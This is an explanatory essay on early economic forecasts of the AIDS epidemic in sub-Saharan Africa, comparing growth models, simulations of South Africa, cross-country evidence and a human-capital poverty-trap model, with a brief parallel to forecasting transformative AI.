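# Forecasts of the AIDS epidemic's economic impact and what they teach AI forecasters

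## What was the AIDS epidemic, and what were economists asked to predict?

From the early 1990s, economists tried to forecast what AIDS would do to the economies of sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with the disease lived. AIDS (acquired immune deficiency syndrome) is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that weakens the immune system over years until ordinary infections become fatal. HIV spreads through sex, through blood and from mother to child. Some economists expected almost no change in income per person, others expected economic ruin, and a few expected higher average incomes. Enough time has passed to compare these forecasts with what happened.

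### The epidemic

Doctors identified the first African AIDS cases in the early 1980s. Epstein's *The Demographic Impact of HIV/AIDS*, a 2004 survey that draws on US Census Bureau estimates, reports that by the end of 2003 over 20 million people had died and some 38 million were living with the virus. About 25 million of them were in sub-Saharan Africa, which had little more than a tenth of the world's people. HIV spread there largely through sex between men and women, and it spread fast in the south of the continent. In Francistown, Botswana, 7 percent of pregnant women tested positive in 1991 and 44 percent in 2000.

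Most diseases kill mainly the very young, the old and the weak. In an ordinary population, a graph of death rates by age is shaped like a J. Rates are slightly raised for infants, very low through youth and early adulthood, and climb after middle age. AIDS added a hump in the middle of the curve because people caught the virus as young adults and died some years later, at the ages when they would normally have been working and raising children.

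The time from infection to death mattered a good deal to forecasters. For a long time they assumed a median of nine years without treatment. *The Spectrum projection package* (Stover, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which describes the software behind the United Nations' AIDS estimates, traces that figure mainly to a single group of patients in Masaka, Uganda. When studies from more countries came in, the modellers raised the median to 10.5 years for men and 11.5 for women in most countries.

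A lag of that length makes an epidemic slow and, for a while, predictable. The people dying in 2004 had mostly caught the virus in the mid-1990s. A government that knew how many of its adults had HIV therefore knew roughly how many would die over the coming decade without treatment. Antiretroviral therapy (ART) suppresses HIV and lets people live and work for decades, but few Africans could get it when economists made most of these forecasts. Its later spread is the main reason deaths fell. *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026), from the United Nations programme UNAIDS, reports that yearly deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004 and fell to 570,000 in 2025, with 32.1 million people on ART. About 44 million people have died since the epidemic began.

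Three countries illustrate the scale of the epidemic around 2003. The figures come from Haacker's chapter *HIV/AIDS* in a 2004 book he edited for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty and advises them on economic policy. HIV prevalence is the share of people who have the virus at a given time.

| | Botswana | South Africa | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
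| HIV prevalence, ages 15–49, end of 2003 | 37.3% | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Deaths in 2004, ages 15–49, all causes | 3.8% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Deaths in 2004, ages 15–49, from AIDS | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Life expectancy at birth, with AIDS | 34.2 years | 44.1 years | 39.4 years |
| Life expectancy at birth, without AIDS | 75.7 years | 66.7 years | 56.2 years |
| Children aged 17 and under who had lost a parent, 2003 | 20.0% | 12.9% | 18.3% |

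At Botswana's rate, an employer with a hundred workers would expect nearly four of them to die every year. Without AIDS, it would expect about one death every ten years. Zambia's death rate for these ages had almost quadrupled, and AIDS deaths there peaked among women in their late thirties and men in their early forties. In Botswana, three quarters of orphans had lost a parent to AIDS.

These are the estimates of the time, and they were probably too high. Officials had based them largely on blood tests of pregnant women at clinics. After 2001, thirty countries tested samples of the whole adult population, and in almost all of them prevalence was lower than previously published, according to UNAIDS's *Status of the global HIV epidemic* (2008). For Zambia, the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, compares a published estimate of 21.5 percent for 2001 with a household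 survey's 15.6 percent. (The 16.5 percent in the table is a later estimate.) So some of the economists started from prevalence figures that were too high.

### Output, income and the baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a country's total yearly output. GDP per person is that output divided by the population, and economists use it as a rough measure of average income. An epidemic that kills workers reduces both output and the number of people who share it, so GDP can fall even if GDP per person does not.

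Take an invented country of 10 million people with a GDP of $10 billion, or $1,000 each. Suppose that without AIDS its output would grow by 4 percent a year and its population by 3 percent, and that AIDS takes one percentage point off both. Ten years on, it looks like this:

| After ten years | GDP | Population | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIDS | $14.8 billion | 13.4 million | $1,101 |
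| With AIDS | $13.4 billion | 12.2 million | $1,102 |

AIDS has lowered total output by 9 percent but left average income unchanged. That average does not reflect the loss of the 1.2 million people missing from the second row. The following sections call a forecast near-neutral if it predicted almost no change in income per person, even if total output grew more slowly.

The first row is the no-AIDS baseline, the path the economy would have followed without the epidemic. Every estimate of loss is measured against such a baseline, which demographers have to construct because nobody can observe it. Epstein explains that the Census Bureau's version uses the same fertility rates with and without AIDS, which probably understates how many children people would have had without the epidemic.

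A temporary slowdown lowers the level of output permanently, but not its growth rate. If the slowdown lasts only those ten years and output then grows at 4 percent again, output stays 9 percent below its baseline, but the gap stops widening. If growth instead stays a point lower permanently, the gap reaches 25 percent after thirty years and keeps widening. *The impact of HIV/AIDS on human development in African countries* (Boutayeb, 2009) cites a World Bank projection that South Africa's GDP in 2010 would be 17 percent lower than it would be without AIDS. This projection is about the level of GDP, and the economy could grow every year and still end up there, since ten years of growth about two points below the baseline would produce a gap of that size.

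The temporary slowdown and the permanent one produce identical data during the first ten years. The economist René Bonnel found that between 1990 and 1997 a country with 15 percent prevalence lost about one percentage point of yearly growth in GDP per person. Haacker objected that nobody could yet tell whether Bonnel had measured a lasting change in growth or a temporary slowdown as the economy moved to a lower level, so it was not safe to extrapolate his result past 1997.

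The last distinction is between a forecast and a conditional projection. "GDP will be $13.4 billion in ten years" is a forecast, and it is wrong if the drugs arrive in year three. Adding "if nobody gets treatment" makes it a conditional projection, which the arrival of drugs does not refute because the condition no longer holds. Epstein's figures are conditional projections. She puts South Africa's death rate in 2005 at 21 per 1,000 people, against 7 without AIDS, and states that the calculation assumes no one receives treatment. Quoting the 21 without that assumption turns it into a forecast she did not make.

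### What else the epidemic might change

The example of the invented country assumed that AIDS took a percentage point off output growth. A real forecaster has to explain where the lost output comes from, starting with the number of workers and then their human capital, which is economists' term for the skills, knowledge and health that make people productive. AIDS reduces people's human capital while they are ill and destroys it when they die. A study by Fox and colleagues, cited by Haacker, found that tea pickers on one Kenyan estate who died of AIDS or retired because of it earned 16 percent less than usual in their second-to-last year at work.

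It can also discourage the living from acquiring skills. Haacker considers a firm whose staff quit at a rate of 10 percent a year and which discounts future earnings at 5 percent a year. If the yearly death rate among its workers rises from 0.25 percent to 3 percent, the return on training them drops by about 15 percent. Parents deciding whether to pay school fees make a similar calculation. Deaths also interrupt what economists call intergenerational transmission, the passing of human capital from parents or experienced workers to the young.

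AIDS could also lower total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that changes in capital and labour do not explain. A factory with the same machines and headcount produces less if its only trained electrician dies and the line stands idle until someone replaces him. According to Haacker, most forecasters assumed that each extra percentage point in the rate of new AIDS cases would lower TFP by 0.5 to 1 percent.

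All of this treats AIDS as a change in the economy's inputs. A structural shock also changes relationships that a model treats as fixed, such as how households decide what to save. Most early forecasters assumed that households would save a little less because they had medical bills to pay. Freire (2002), studying South Africa, let people in her model respond to the prospect of an early death, which gives them less reason to save. She estimated that saving as a share of GDP would be about 14 percent lower by 2010, a much bigger drop than the usual method gives. Haacker wrote more generally that the growth models in use "may not be structurally stable in such a dramatically altered setting".

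### Who wanted a number, and what they got

At the launch of the IMF book, Haacker put the economists' question plainly: what happens to an economy that loses 5, 10 or 20 percent of its available workers over ten years? In the book's *Foreword*, he names its intended readers, including finance ministry officials working out their country's fiscal position, IMF staff and their counterparts negotiating a loan programme, donor agencies, and campaigners for a bigger response to the disease.

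Different users of the forecasts needed different numbers. Finance ministries needed total GDP because tax revenue follows total output, and AIDS was slowing revenue growth while raising spending on care, survivors' pensions and replacements for civil servants who had died. Anyone worried about living standards needed GDP per person. Donors deciding whether to pay for prevention needed the conditional projection, which estimated the cost of doing nothing. Donors mattered because foreign grants covered more than three quarters of the $4.2 billion spent on AIDS in low-income countries in 2003, though the grants rarely covered indirect costs such as a larger government payroll.

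Economists' estimates also carried more weight than health campaigners' did. Keith Hansen, who managed the World Bank's AIDS campaign team for Africa, joked at the launch that when the AIDS community says something it is advocacy, but "when the IMF says something, it is orthodoxy" (transcript, IMF 2004). This difference in authority explains why the size of the estimate mattered so much to people who already knew that the epidemic was a catastrophe.

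The economists gave three incompatible verdicts on income per person:

- **Little effect.** Those who used standard growth models mostly found a small change, because a workforce that grows more slowly leaves more capital for each worker; in Haacker's own worked example, with prevalence at 10 percent, income per person ends up half a percent lower.
- **Large loss or collapse.** Those who concentrated on schooling and families found far worse, with Ferreira and Pessoa (2003) projecting that Zambia would lose a third of its income per person, and Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach warning that South Africa's economy could collapse within a few generations.
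- **Gain.** A study for the bank ING Barings in 2000 projected that by 2010 AIDS would cut South Africa's GDP by 3.1 percent and its labour supply, weighted by skill, by 12.8 percent, which implied a substantial rise in income per person.

On Haacker's reading, the gain in the ING Barings study seems to come from falling unemployment and stronger demand per head. Arndt and Lewis (2001) used the same population projections with a different economic model and found that South Africa's GDP per person would be 8 percent lower by 2010. Both studies assumed the same deaths, so the epidemiology does not explain their opposite results.

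Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Its forecasters are in a position similar to that of the AIDS economists, who had to model a slow, deep shock with tools fitted to ordinary times. The AIDS economists' answers depended heavily on which relationships they allowed the shock to change. This parallel is an inference, not a finding of the AIDS literature, and it holds only as far as AI and AIDS turn out to affect economies through similar mechanisms.

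## How did models arrive at almost no effect on income per person?

Most economists who forecast a small effect used the Solow model, a growth model in which output depends on capital, labour and productivity, with fixed rates of saving and population growth. To represent AIDS, they changed a few of the model's inputs and compared the result with a baseline without AIDS. Lower productivity and saving reduced income per person in the model, but slower population growth offset most of the loss because fewer people had to share the country's machines and buildings.

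By the late 1990s this was the standard view. Arndt (2002), in *HIV/AIDS, Human Capital, and Economic Prospects for Mozambique*, recalls that the World Bank's 1997 report *Confronting AIDS* had a section headed "AIDS Has Little Net Macroeconomic Impact", which he took to reflect the consensus. Economists then found a much bigger loss using a larger simulation of South Africa, and those who compared countries statistically disagreed with one another.

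### How a slower-growing workforce raises income

Haacker writes the model with two kinds of worker, highly skilled and unskilled. Total output, Y, is

Y = A × Kᵅ × (eₕpₕL)ᵝ × (eᵤpᵤL)ᵞ

Here K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers and A is TFP. Skilled and unskilled workers make up shares pₕ and pᵤ of the workforce, with efficiencies eₕ and eᵤ. The exponents α, β and γ equal the shares of national income that go to owners of capital, skilled workers and unskilled workers, and they add up to one.

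Each year people save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of existing capital wears out. If the workforce grows at a rate n, some of the investment also has to equip new workers. Suppose each worker has $100 of capital, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and the workforce grows by 3 percent. Keeping every worker at $100 then takes $8 of investment per worker, $5 for replacement and $3 to equip new workers. If the economy invests less than that, capital per worker falls because the workforce grows faster than capital, which economists call capital dilution. If AIDS slows workforce growth to 2 percent, keeping every worker at $100 takes only $7, so an economy that still invests $8 per worker adds $1 to each worker's capital.

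The build-up does not go on forever. Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before it, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital and equipping newcomers rises in proportion to the stock, until investment only just covers that cost. At that point, which economists call the steady state, output per worker is

y = A^(1/(β+γ)) × [s/(δ+n)]^(α/(β+γ)) × (eₕpₕ)^(β/(β+γ)) × (eᵤpᵤ)^(γ/(β+γ))

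AIDS enters this formula through four channels. The productivity channel covers A, which falls when deaths and absences disrupt production, and the two efficiency terms, which fall when novices replace experienced workers. The exponent on A is greater than one because an economy that produces less also invests less, and so ends up with less capital.

AIDS can also change income per person by changing the skill mix of the workforce. If it kills skilled workers faster than unskilled ones, the skilled share of the workforce falls, and average income falls with it. In a numerical example of Haacker's, skilled workers are 20 percent of the workforce and receive 28 percent of national income, while unskilled workers receive 35 percent. A drop in the skilled share from 20 to 19 percent would then lower income per person by about 1.6 percent, and a rise in the share would increase it. The direction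 of the effect depends on which workers catch HIV. Researchers in South Africa and Botswana mostly found higher prevalence among less skilled workers, which raises average income in the model, but Haacker found no pattern that held across countries.

The saving rate, s, falls if families pay medical bills out of money they would have saved. Population growth, n, also falls, which raises income per person because n is in the denominator.

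### A worked example

Suppose that capital receives a third of national income and that 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. The exponent on s/(δ+n) is one half and the exponent on A is 1.5. If AIDS slows population growth from 3 to 2 percent, δ+n falls from 8 to 7 percent, and steady-state income per person rises by the square root of 8/7, or about 7 percent. If AIDS also lowers TFP by 4.5 percent, income per person is multiplied by 0.955 to the power 1.5, which lowers it by about 7 percent and leaves it almost unchanged overall.

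| What AIDS changes | Steady-state income per person |
|---|---|
| Population growth falls from 3% to 2% | +6.9% |
| TFP falls by 4.5% | −6.7% |
| Both | −0.2% |
| Both, and the saving rate falls from 20% to 18% | −5.3% |

The first two effects nearly cancel only because they come from separate assumptions that happen to give results of about the same size. Adding a two-point fall in the saving rate, as in the last row, turns a near-neutral forecast into a 5 percent loss of income. Nobody in the early 1990s had the data to rule out such a fall. Freire estimated that South African saving would fall by about 14 percent, which by itself would cut income by 7 percent on these assumptions.

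The result also depends on how fast capital wears out, which has nothing to do with AIDS. At 10 percent a year, the rate Haacker uses, slower population growth raises income by only 4 percent, and the same TFP loss leaves people 3 percent poorer.

A 4.5 percent fall in TFP is also large by the standards of this literature. The usual rule of thumb is that TFP falls by at most 1 percent for each extra percentage point in the rate of new AIDS cases, so a 4.5 percent fall would require at least 4.5 percent of people to develop AIDS every year. In Botswana, 3.7 percent of people aged 15 to 49 died of AIDS in 2004. A forecaster who followed the rule would therefore usually get a productivity loss too small to offset the gain from slower population growth, and would need lower saving or lost skills to bring the net effect on income per person down to zero or below.

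The gain also arrives slowly, because extra capital accumulates over decades, while lower TFP reduces output at once. In the example, income closes a little under 5 percent of the remaining gap to its steady state each year. If both changes happened overnight, income per person would drop by 4.5 percent and would still be about 3 percent down after ten years and about 2 percent down after twenty.

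### Can the extra capital leave the country?

The explanation so far assumes a closed economy, in which people invest their savings at home. Haacker points out that when each worker has more capital, the return on capital falls, which gives investors a reason to send their money abroad if they can. Governments and businesses at the time feared that a worsening outlook would drive investment away, but the standard model assumed this couldn't happen.

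He works through an example of a country with an HIV prevalence of 10 percent, first as a closed economy and then as an open one. Growth in the working population falls from 3 to 2 percent, the saving rate falls from 15 to 14.7 percent, and TFP falls by 1.5 percent. Skilled workers become 2 percent less productive and unskilled workers 1 percent less. In the open economy, investors move capital until it earns the world rate of return.

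| Source of the change | Closed economy: output and income per person | Open economy: output per person | Open economy: income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | −2.4% | −2.4% | −2.4% |
| Saving | −1.2% | 0 | −0.7% |
| Population growth | +4.5% | 0 | +2.8% |
| Skilled workers' efficiency | −0.9% | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| Unskilled workers' efficiency | −0.6% | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| Total | −0.5% | −3.8% | −1.7% |

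(The parts do not add up exactly, because of rounding and because the effects multiply.) In the open economy, output per person falls by 3.8 percent, because the capital that would have offset the epidemic's effect has gone abroad. Residents still earn interest on that capital, so their income falls by only 1.7 percent. None of these losses is catastrophic, but the loss of output is more than seven times larger in the open economy, even though both versions assume the same epidemic.

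The formula gives output per worker, which moves in step with income per person only if the ratio of workers to everyone else stays the same. Haacker's demographic tables indicate that AIDS changed this ratio. In Botswana, AIDS raised the number of people outside the ages of 15 to 49 from 89 to 96 for every hundred within them, which by itself would lower income per person by about 3.5 percent. In Zambia, it lowered the number slightly, from 117 to 114, which would raise income per person by about 1 percent.

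Arndt reports that demographers expected the ratio of dependants to workers in Mozambique to fall by about 14 percent between 2000 and 2010, even as the number of orphans rose steeply. Fewer babies would be born because many women would die before the end of their childbearing years, while the country's many young people would keep reaching working age. A fall in births can therefore make income per person look better for a decade or two.

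### Thirty countries, then Tanzania and Malawi

Over's *The macroeconomic impact of AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa* (1992), a World Bank working paper, projected economic growth in 30 countries from 1990 to 2025 with and without the epidemic. Over measured the impact as the difference between the two trend growth rates, and noted that an epidemic that only slowed population growth would raise income per person. Two further assumptions turned this gain into a loss. Bloom and Mahal's *Does the AIDS Epidemic Really Threaten Economic Growth?* (1995) reports that Over assumed AIDS would disproportionately affect more educated people, and that families and governments would cover half the cost of medical care by saving less.

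The result was a loss of about 0.15 percentage points a year in the growth of GDP per person for the average country, and 0.33 points in the worst case. Over 35 years, that adds up to about 5 percent of income in the average country and 11 percent in the worst case. Accounts of Over's result for the ten countries with the most advanced epidemics differ. Bloom and Mahal give a loss of 0.6 points a year, while McDonald and Roberts (2004), in *AIDS and Economic Growth*, put it at around a third of a point. Bloom and Mahal considered even a loss of 0.15 points sizeable in a region where income per person had shrunk by 1.2 percent a year between 1980 and 1991.

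*Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of AIDS, with an Application to Tanzania* (Cuddington 1993) estimated that by 2010 Tanzania's GDP would be 15 to 25 percent below its no-AIDS path and its income per person 0 to 10 percent below. The midpoints of those ranges imply a population about 16 percent smaller, which accounts for most of the lost output. According to McDonald and Roberts, Cuddington showed that in a simple model of this kind AIDS could raise or lower capital per worker and income per person, because slower workforce growth raises them and lower saving reduces them.

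Cuddington and Hancock (1994), in *Assessing the impact of AIDS on the growth path*, applied a modified Solow model to Malawi for 1985 to 2010, with a "medium" and an "extreme" epidemic. McDonald and Roberts report that AIDS could lower Malawi's GDP growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, which over 25 years would leave the economy about 30 percent smaller than its baseline. Using the midpoint of the mild and severe scenarios in this work on Tanzania and Malawi, Bloom and Mahal put the loss in the growth of GDP per person at a quarter of a point a year, or about 6 percent of income by 2010. The same study could therefore seem much more important to a reader concerned with total output than to one concerned with living standards.

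The forecasters found small effects even though they assumed a severe epidemic. They used World Bank projections of AIDS cases from the late 1980s that Bloom and Mahal thought far too high; for Tanzania, the projected yearly rise in cases was nearly double the rate Bloom and Mahal calculated from newer data. The effects were small because the model allowed AIDS to change only the number of workers, their efficiency and the amount saved. Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach later criticized this approach for leaving out the family, where children acquire much of their human capital.

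The length of the forecast also mattered. In *The economic impact of AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa*, Azomahou, Boucekkine and Diene (2008) extended Cuddington and Hancock's model so that shorter lives gave people less reason to stay in school. They applied it to South Africa and found no dramatic effect on growth in the short term but a potentially devastating one over the medium and long run. A fifteen-year forecast could therefore have shown a small effect with or without the change to schooling.

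### A larger model of South Africa

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, fitted to one country's accounts, simulates many linked industries and households. Kambou, Devarajan and Over built one for Cameroon in 1992, with eleven industries. When they assumed that AIDS killed 0.8 percent of the workforce each year and 6 percent of skilled urban workers, GDP growth in the model fell by nearly two percentage points a year. Their model had no time dimension, though, so lower investment in one year could not shrink the capital stock in the next.

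Arndt and Lewis (2000), in *The Macro Implications of HIV/AIDS in South Africa*, let those losses accumulate. Their model had fourteen industries, four kinds of labour and five household income groups. They fitted it to South Africa's 1997 accounts and ran it year by year to 2010, with and without AIDS, using ING Barings' projections of deaths and workforce growth.

Summaries often misstate Arndt and Lewis's results. They projected that GDP in 2010 would be 17 percent below the no-AIDS baseline and GDP per person about 8 percent below, which implies a population about 10 percent smaller. The worst year was 2008, when GDP growth with AIDS fell to around 1 percent, 2.6 points below the baseline. The average loss over the thirteen years was about 1.4 points a year. Arndt and Lewis also calculated spending per person excluding food, medical services and AIDS-related government spending, reasoning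 that treating a disease does not make anyone better off than never having had it. By that measure, survivors would be 13 percent worse off.

They then removed the channels one after another to see how much each contributed.

| Channel | What Arndt and Lewis assumed | Share of the GDP loss in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Government borrowing | Health rises from 15% to 26% of the government's day-to-day spending, and borrowing covers the increase | 45% |
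| TFP | Productivity growth slows as deaths rise, to half its baseline rate in 2010 | 34% |
| Workforce | Slower growth in each skill group, with unskilled labour starting to shrink in 2009 | 13% |
| Workers' efficiency | Workers with AIDS are half as productive for their last two years | 8% |

The largest part of the loss therefore comes from a decision about public finance, while deaths and sickness among workers account for only about a fifth. In this model, savings limit investment, so when the government borrows to pay for AIDS care, it takes money that firms would have invested. Total saving falls from 17.0 to 14.2 percent of GDP. In the Solow example above, a proportional fall of that size would eventually lower income per person by almost 9 percent. Arndt and Lewis warn that each channel's share of the loss can depend on the order in which they removed the channels.

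Their figures allow another calculation that they did not make. If the government paid for AIDS care by cutting other spending, and TFP growth did not slow, only the effects in the last two rows of the table would remain. GDP would then be about 3.6 percent below the baseline and the population 10 percent smaller, so income per person would be roughly 7 percent higher with AIDS than without. ING Barings forecast a similar result, with GDP 3.1 percent lower and average income higher. The two models work differently and the similarity may be luck, but it suggests that assumptions about borrowing and productivity growth account for much of the gap between their forecasts.

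Arndt and Lewis assumed that South African health spending would grow by 6.9 percent a year, only modestly faster than its 5.7 percent annual growth after inflation between 1992 and 1997. They also assumed that the government would borrow to cover the increase, which was a guess about politics. Cutting other budgets instead looks harmless in the model, partly because they had not yet linked education spending to workers' skills. In the model, a government that closed schools to pay for clinics would therefore seem to avoid most of the epidemic's economic damage.

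They based their assumptions about TFP more on arguments than on measurements. Executives and officials would spend their time on the epidemic instead of on improving production, expensive machines would stand idle when trained staff died, contracts would be harder to enforce, and workers who expected to die young might have little interest in new methods. These effects are all plausible, but the arguments aren't enough to determine whether productivity growth should fall by half or by a tenth. The modelers called the evidence behind their parameters "fairly limited".

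Arndt and Lewis also tested the popular argument that the effect would be small because many African countries had large numbers of unemployed or underemployed people, who could presumably replace workers who died. Bloom and Mahal gave this as a reason to doubt the gloomier forecasts, and it seemed to fit South Africa, where about half of less skilled workers had no job. In the simulation, the unemployment rate among less skilled workers rose slightly. AIDS reduced the number of people looking for work, but the smaller economy also offered fewer jobs. Cuddington had found that his results for Tanzania barely changed when he allowed for surplus labour. Haacker called the argument "at best misleading" because it takes the number of formal jobs as given. Formal employers rely heavily on qualified staff, and when AIDS kills some of them, demand for unskilled workers is likely to fall too.

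Other modellers reached different answers by making different assumptions about international capital flows. BIDPA, Botswana's policy institute, found a negligible effect on income per person there. Arndt and Lewis trace the difference to BIDPA's assumption that foreign investors would make up any shortfall in domestic savings, which is reasonable for a diamond exporter with an excellent credit rating. Arndt and Lewis had held South Africa's foreign inflows at their low 1997 level. In Haacker's example, opening the economy made the loss bigger because capital flowed out as its return fell. BIDPA's assumption removed the harm from lower saving, but full capital mobility would also have removed the benefit of slower population growth.

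South Africa's Bureau for Economic Research forecast in 2001 that AIDS would take 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points off yearly GDP growth but add 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points to the growth of GDP per person. Nattrass (2003) observed in *AIDS, Economic Growth and Income Distribution in South Africa* that modellers disagreed about whether the epidemic would raise or lower the country's GDP per person.

### Evidence from comparing countries

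Instead of making these assumptions, Bloom and Mahal compared growth in GDP per person with the yearly rise in AIDS cases across 51 countries, 17 of them African, first for 1980 to 1992 and then for 1987 to 1992. Only the United States had direct counts of AIDS cases, so they calculated the others from HIV surveys, using software that estimates later illness from infections.

In a 1997 paper in the *Journal of Econometrics*, Bloom and Mahal compared countries' AIDS rates with their economic growth. Each additional AIDS case per thousand people per year was associated with growth 0.86 percentage points lower. The link nearly disappeared when they accounted for other things that affect growth, such as a country's initial income, schooling, openness to trade and earlier growth. What remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero. African countries had grown slowly and had a lot of AIDS,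 but in these data AIDS did not seem to explain the slow growth. Bloom and Mahal concluded that there was "more flash than substance" to the claim that the epidemic held economies back.

This provides only limited support for the near-neutral forecasts. When Bloom and Mahal applied their estimates to the AIDS cases they expected in Tanzania, the estimated effect on growth ranged from a loss of 0.21 points a year to a gain of 1.01 points, depending on the specification. The Solow modellers had predicted losses of 0.15 to 0.25 points for typical cases. With a range that wide, the test cannot distinguish a small loss from no effect, or rule out a substantial gain.

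The bigger problem is that the data ended before most of the deaths that were expected to harm the economy. Bloom and Mahal estimated that 21 percent of Zambian adults had HIV in 1992, but only about 4 percent had ever developed AIDS. People infected in the late 1980s would mostly die in the late 1990s. McDonald and Roberts add that prevalence estimates for the period were only a seventh to a fifth of those that epidemiologists were producing by 2004. They also note that the sample left out South Africa, Botswana, Rwanda, Namibia and Swaziland, all with high infection rates.

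Bloom and Mahal looked for further support in older epidemics. About 24 percent of western Europe's people died during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, and more than two thirds of those deaths were in excess of normal mortality. Medieval historians report that wages rose quickly afterwards, as one would expect if survivors had more land each. But Bloom and Mahal found no significant link between changes in England's population and the wages of farm labourers on the estates of the bishops of Winchester, adjusted for the price of wheat. They found no significant link for French wages either. In India, where influenza killed some 20 million people in 1918 and 1919, the provinces that lost more of their farm population did not see significantly larger drops in the area sown per person.

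The English comparison covers six periods between 1310 and 1449, and the Indian comparison covers thirteen provinces. With so few observations, even a large effect could easily have failed to reach significance, and Bloom and Mahal admitted that the wage comparisons were crude. AIDS also left people ill and in need of care for much longer than plague and influenza, which killed within days or weeks. Bloom and Mahal justified the parallel by arguing that AIDS did not reduce the productivity of uninfected people, but relatives who left work to nurse the sick are an obvious exception.

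By contrast, Bonnel's study of African data, published in 2000, found that AIDS slowed growth in income per person. McDonald and Roberts report his average estimate as a loss of 0.7 percentage points a year, in a sample where growth averaged only 0.4 percent. On that estimate, growth would have been nearly three times as fast without AIDS. Malaria reduced growth by another 0.3 points. Bonnel estimated several equations together, so that HIV could affect growth both directly and by weakening a country's policies and institutions, an effect the Solow modellers had left out. His data were better than Bloom and Mahal's, but they ended in 1997, seven years before yearly AIDS deaths peaked. McDonald and Roberts's own estimates, published in 2004, also showed a negative effect.

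Neither study could fully separate the effect of AIDS from other influences on growth. HIV spread along roads and through towns, and economic growth may have helped it spread by drawing people into cities, or slowed it by paying for clinics and schools. Bloom and Mahal tried to deal with this by predicting AIDS from characteristics such as religion, literacy, urbanisation and the number of doctors. But literacy and urbanisation may well affect growth directly, in which case this method would not isolate the effect of AIDS. Haacker adds that many badly affected countries had unreliable national accounts and rough HIV estimates.

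Bonnel is also credited with the much more alarming claim that a country with 20 percent prevalence loses 2.6 percentage points of growth a year and is 67 percent poorer after twenty years. Haacker and Arndt both report his result as a loss of one point of growth per person at 15 percent prevalence, or about 1.3 points when scaled to 20 percent, so if the 2.6 is his, it probably refers to total GDP. Either way, a loss of 2.6 points would not make a country 67 percent poorer, because an economy that grows at 2.4 percent a year instead of 5 percent is about 40 percent smaller after twenty years.

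The 67 percent figure most likely comes from an arithmetic mistake. A gap of 2.6 percent a year, compounded over twenty years, would leave the economy without AIDS about 67 percent larger than the one with AIDS, and somebody seems to have taken this to mean that the economy with AIDS would be 67 percent smaller. An economy would end up that much smaller after twenty years only if its annual growth were more than five percentage points below its baseline, about twice the gap that Arndt and Lewis projected for South Africa's worst year.

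## How did two models of South Africa predict both collapse and higher incomes?

In the early 2000s, economists built two models of South Africa that included families, which most forecasters who predicted little economic effect had left out. Clive Bell, Shantayanan Devarajan and Hans Gersbach projected that the economy would collapse if nobody acted. Alwyn Young projected that income per person would be higher with the epidemic than without it for about fifty years. Both studies assumed millions of deaths. They differed on how many children people would have, whether parents would keep those children in school, and whether survivors would gain from having more capital each.

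### How a child acquires human capital

*The long-run economic costs of AIDS* (Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach, 2003) used an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation's choices set what the next one starts with. *Thinking About the Long-Run Economic Costs of AIDS*, their chapter in the IMF's 2004 book, explains the model most fully. A generation lasts 30 years. Young adults marry someone with the same human capital as themselves and have children. About ten years later some of the parents die, so a family may be left with both parents, only the mother, only the father, or neither.

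A child's human capital on reaching adulthood, λ′, is

λ′ = z × e × Λ + 1

Here Λ is the combined human capital of the parents who are still alive, and e is the share of childhood, from age 6 to 18, that the child spends in school. The transmission factor z measures how strongly human capital passes from parents to children. The 1 at the end is the human capital of an adult who never went to school. Because the equation multiplies upbringing by schooling, a child of highly skilled parents who never attends school ends up with 1, and so does a full orphan whom nobody supports, even one who attends school.

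Suppose z is 0.8 whichever parent survives, and each parent has 3 units of human capital. The schooling figures below are invented, but they follow the model's pattern, in which poorer families choose less schooling.

| State of the family | Surviving parents' human capital | Schooling | Child's human capital as an adult | Grandchild's human capital, if nobody else dies early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
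| Both parents alive | 6 | 80% | 4.8 | 8.7, with full schooling |
| One parent alive | 3 | 50% | 2.2 | 1.9, with 25% schooling |
| Neither alive | 0 | none | 1 | 1, with no schooling |

In the middle row, one death in the first generation leaves the grandchild worse off than the child, even though AIDS does not affect the child's own marriage. The child grows up with 2.2 units and marries someone who also has 2.2, and the couple is too poor to keep its children in school for long. In the first row, the same equation produces growth.

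Parents in the model decide how much schooling their children get. School is free, but a child in school cannot work, and a working child produces a fifth of what an uneducated adult does. Parents weigh that lost income against their children's future human capital, which they value out of altruism. They count only the children they expect to survive as adults, because they regard schooling as wasted on a child who will die young. Schooling therefore rises with the parents' income, their altruism and their confidence that their children will survive.

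### The poverty trap

These choices give the economy two possible futures. If parents have enough human capital, they keep their children in school long enough for the children to end up with more than they had, and this repeats with each generation. Below a certain threshold, children end up with less human capital than their parents had and give their own children even less schooling, until nobody goes to school and every adult has 1 unit. Economists call this a poverty trap, because a family or country that falls below the threshold keeps getting poorer even if nothing else goes wrong.

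AIDS can raise the threshold. Bell and colleagues drew the threshold on a diagram without giving its value, but their published parameters for South Africa imply one. Without AIDS, it is a little over 2 units per adult. South Africa had 2.62 in 1960 and 3.14 in 1990, so it was safely above the threshold and growing. If parents expect death rates to stay at the level Bell and colleagues assumed for the epidemic, the threshold rises to about 5.6. South Africa's 1990 level is well below that, even though no adult has lost any skills.

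### The projection for South Africa

Bell and colleagues chose parameters that reproduced South Africa's output, workforce and average schooling from 1960 to 1990. They estimated z at 0.818 and the output of an uneducated adult at $3,419 a year in 1995 dollars. With two surviving parents and full schooling, human capital in the model eventually grows by 2 × 0.818 − 1, or about 64 percent per generation (roughly 1.6 percent a year).

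They had only national averages, so they could not follow the four kinds of family separately. They assumed that all surviving adults share the care of all children and treat them alike. They called this assumption "nothing short of heroic" for a country with South Africa's history of apartheid.

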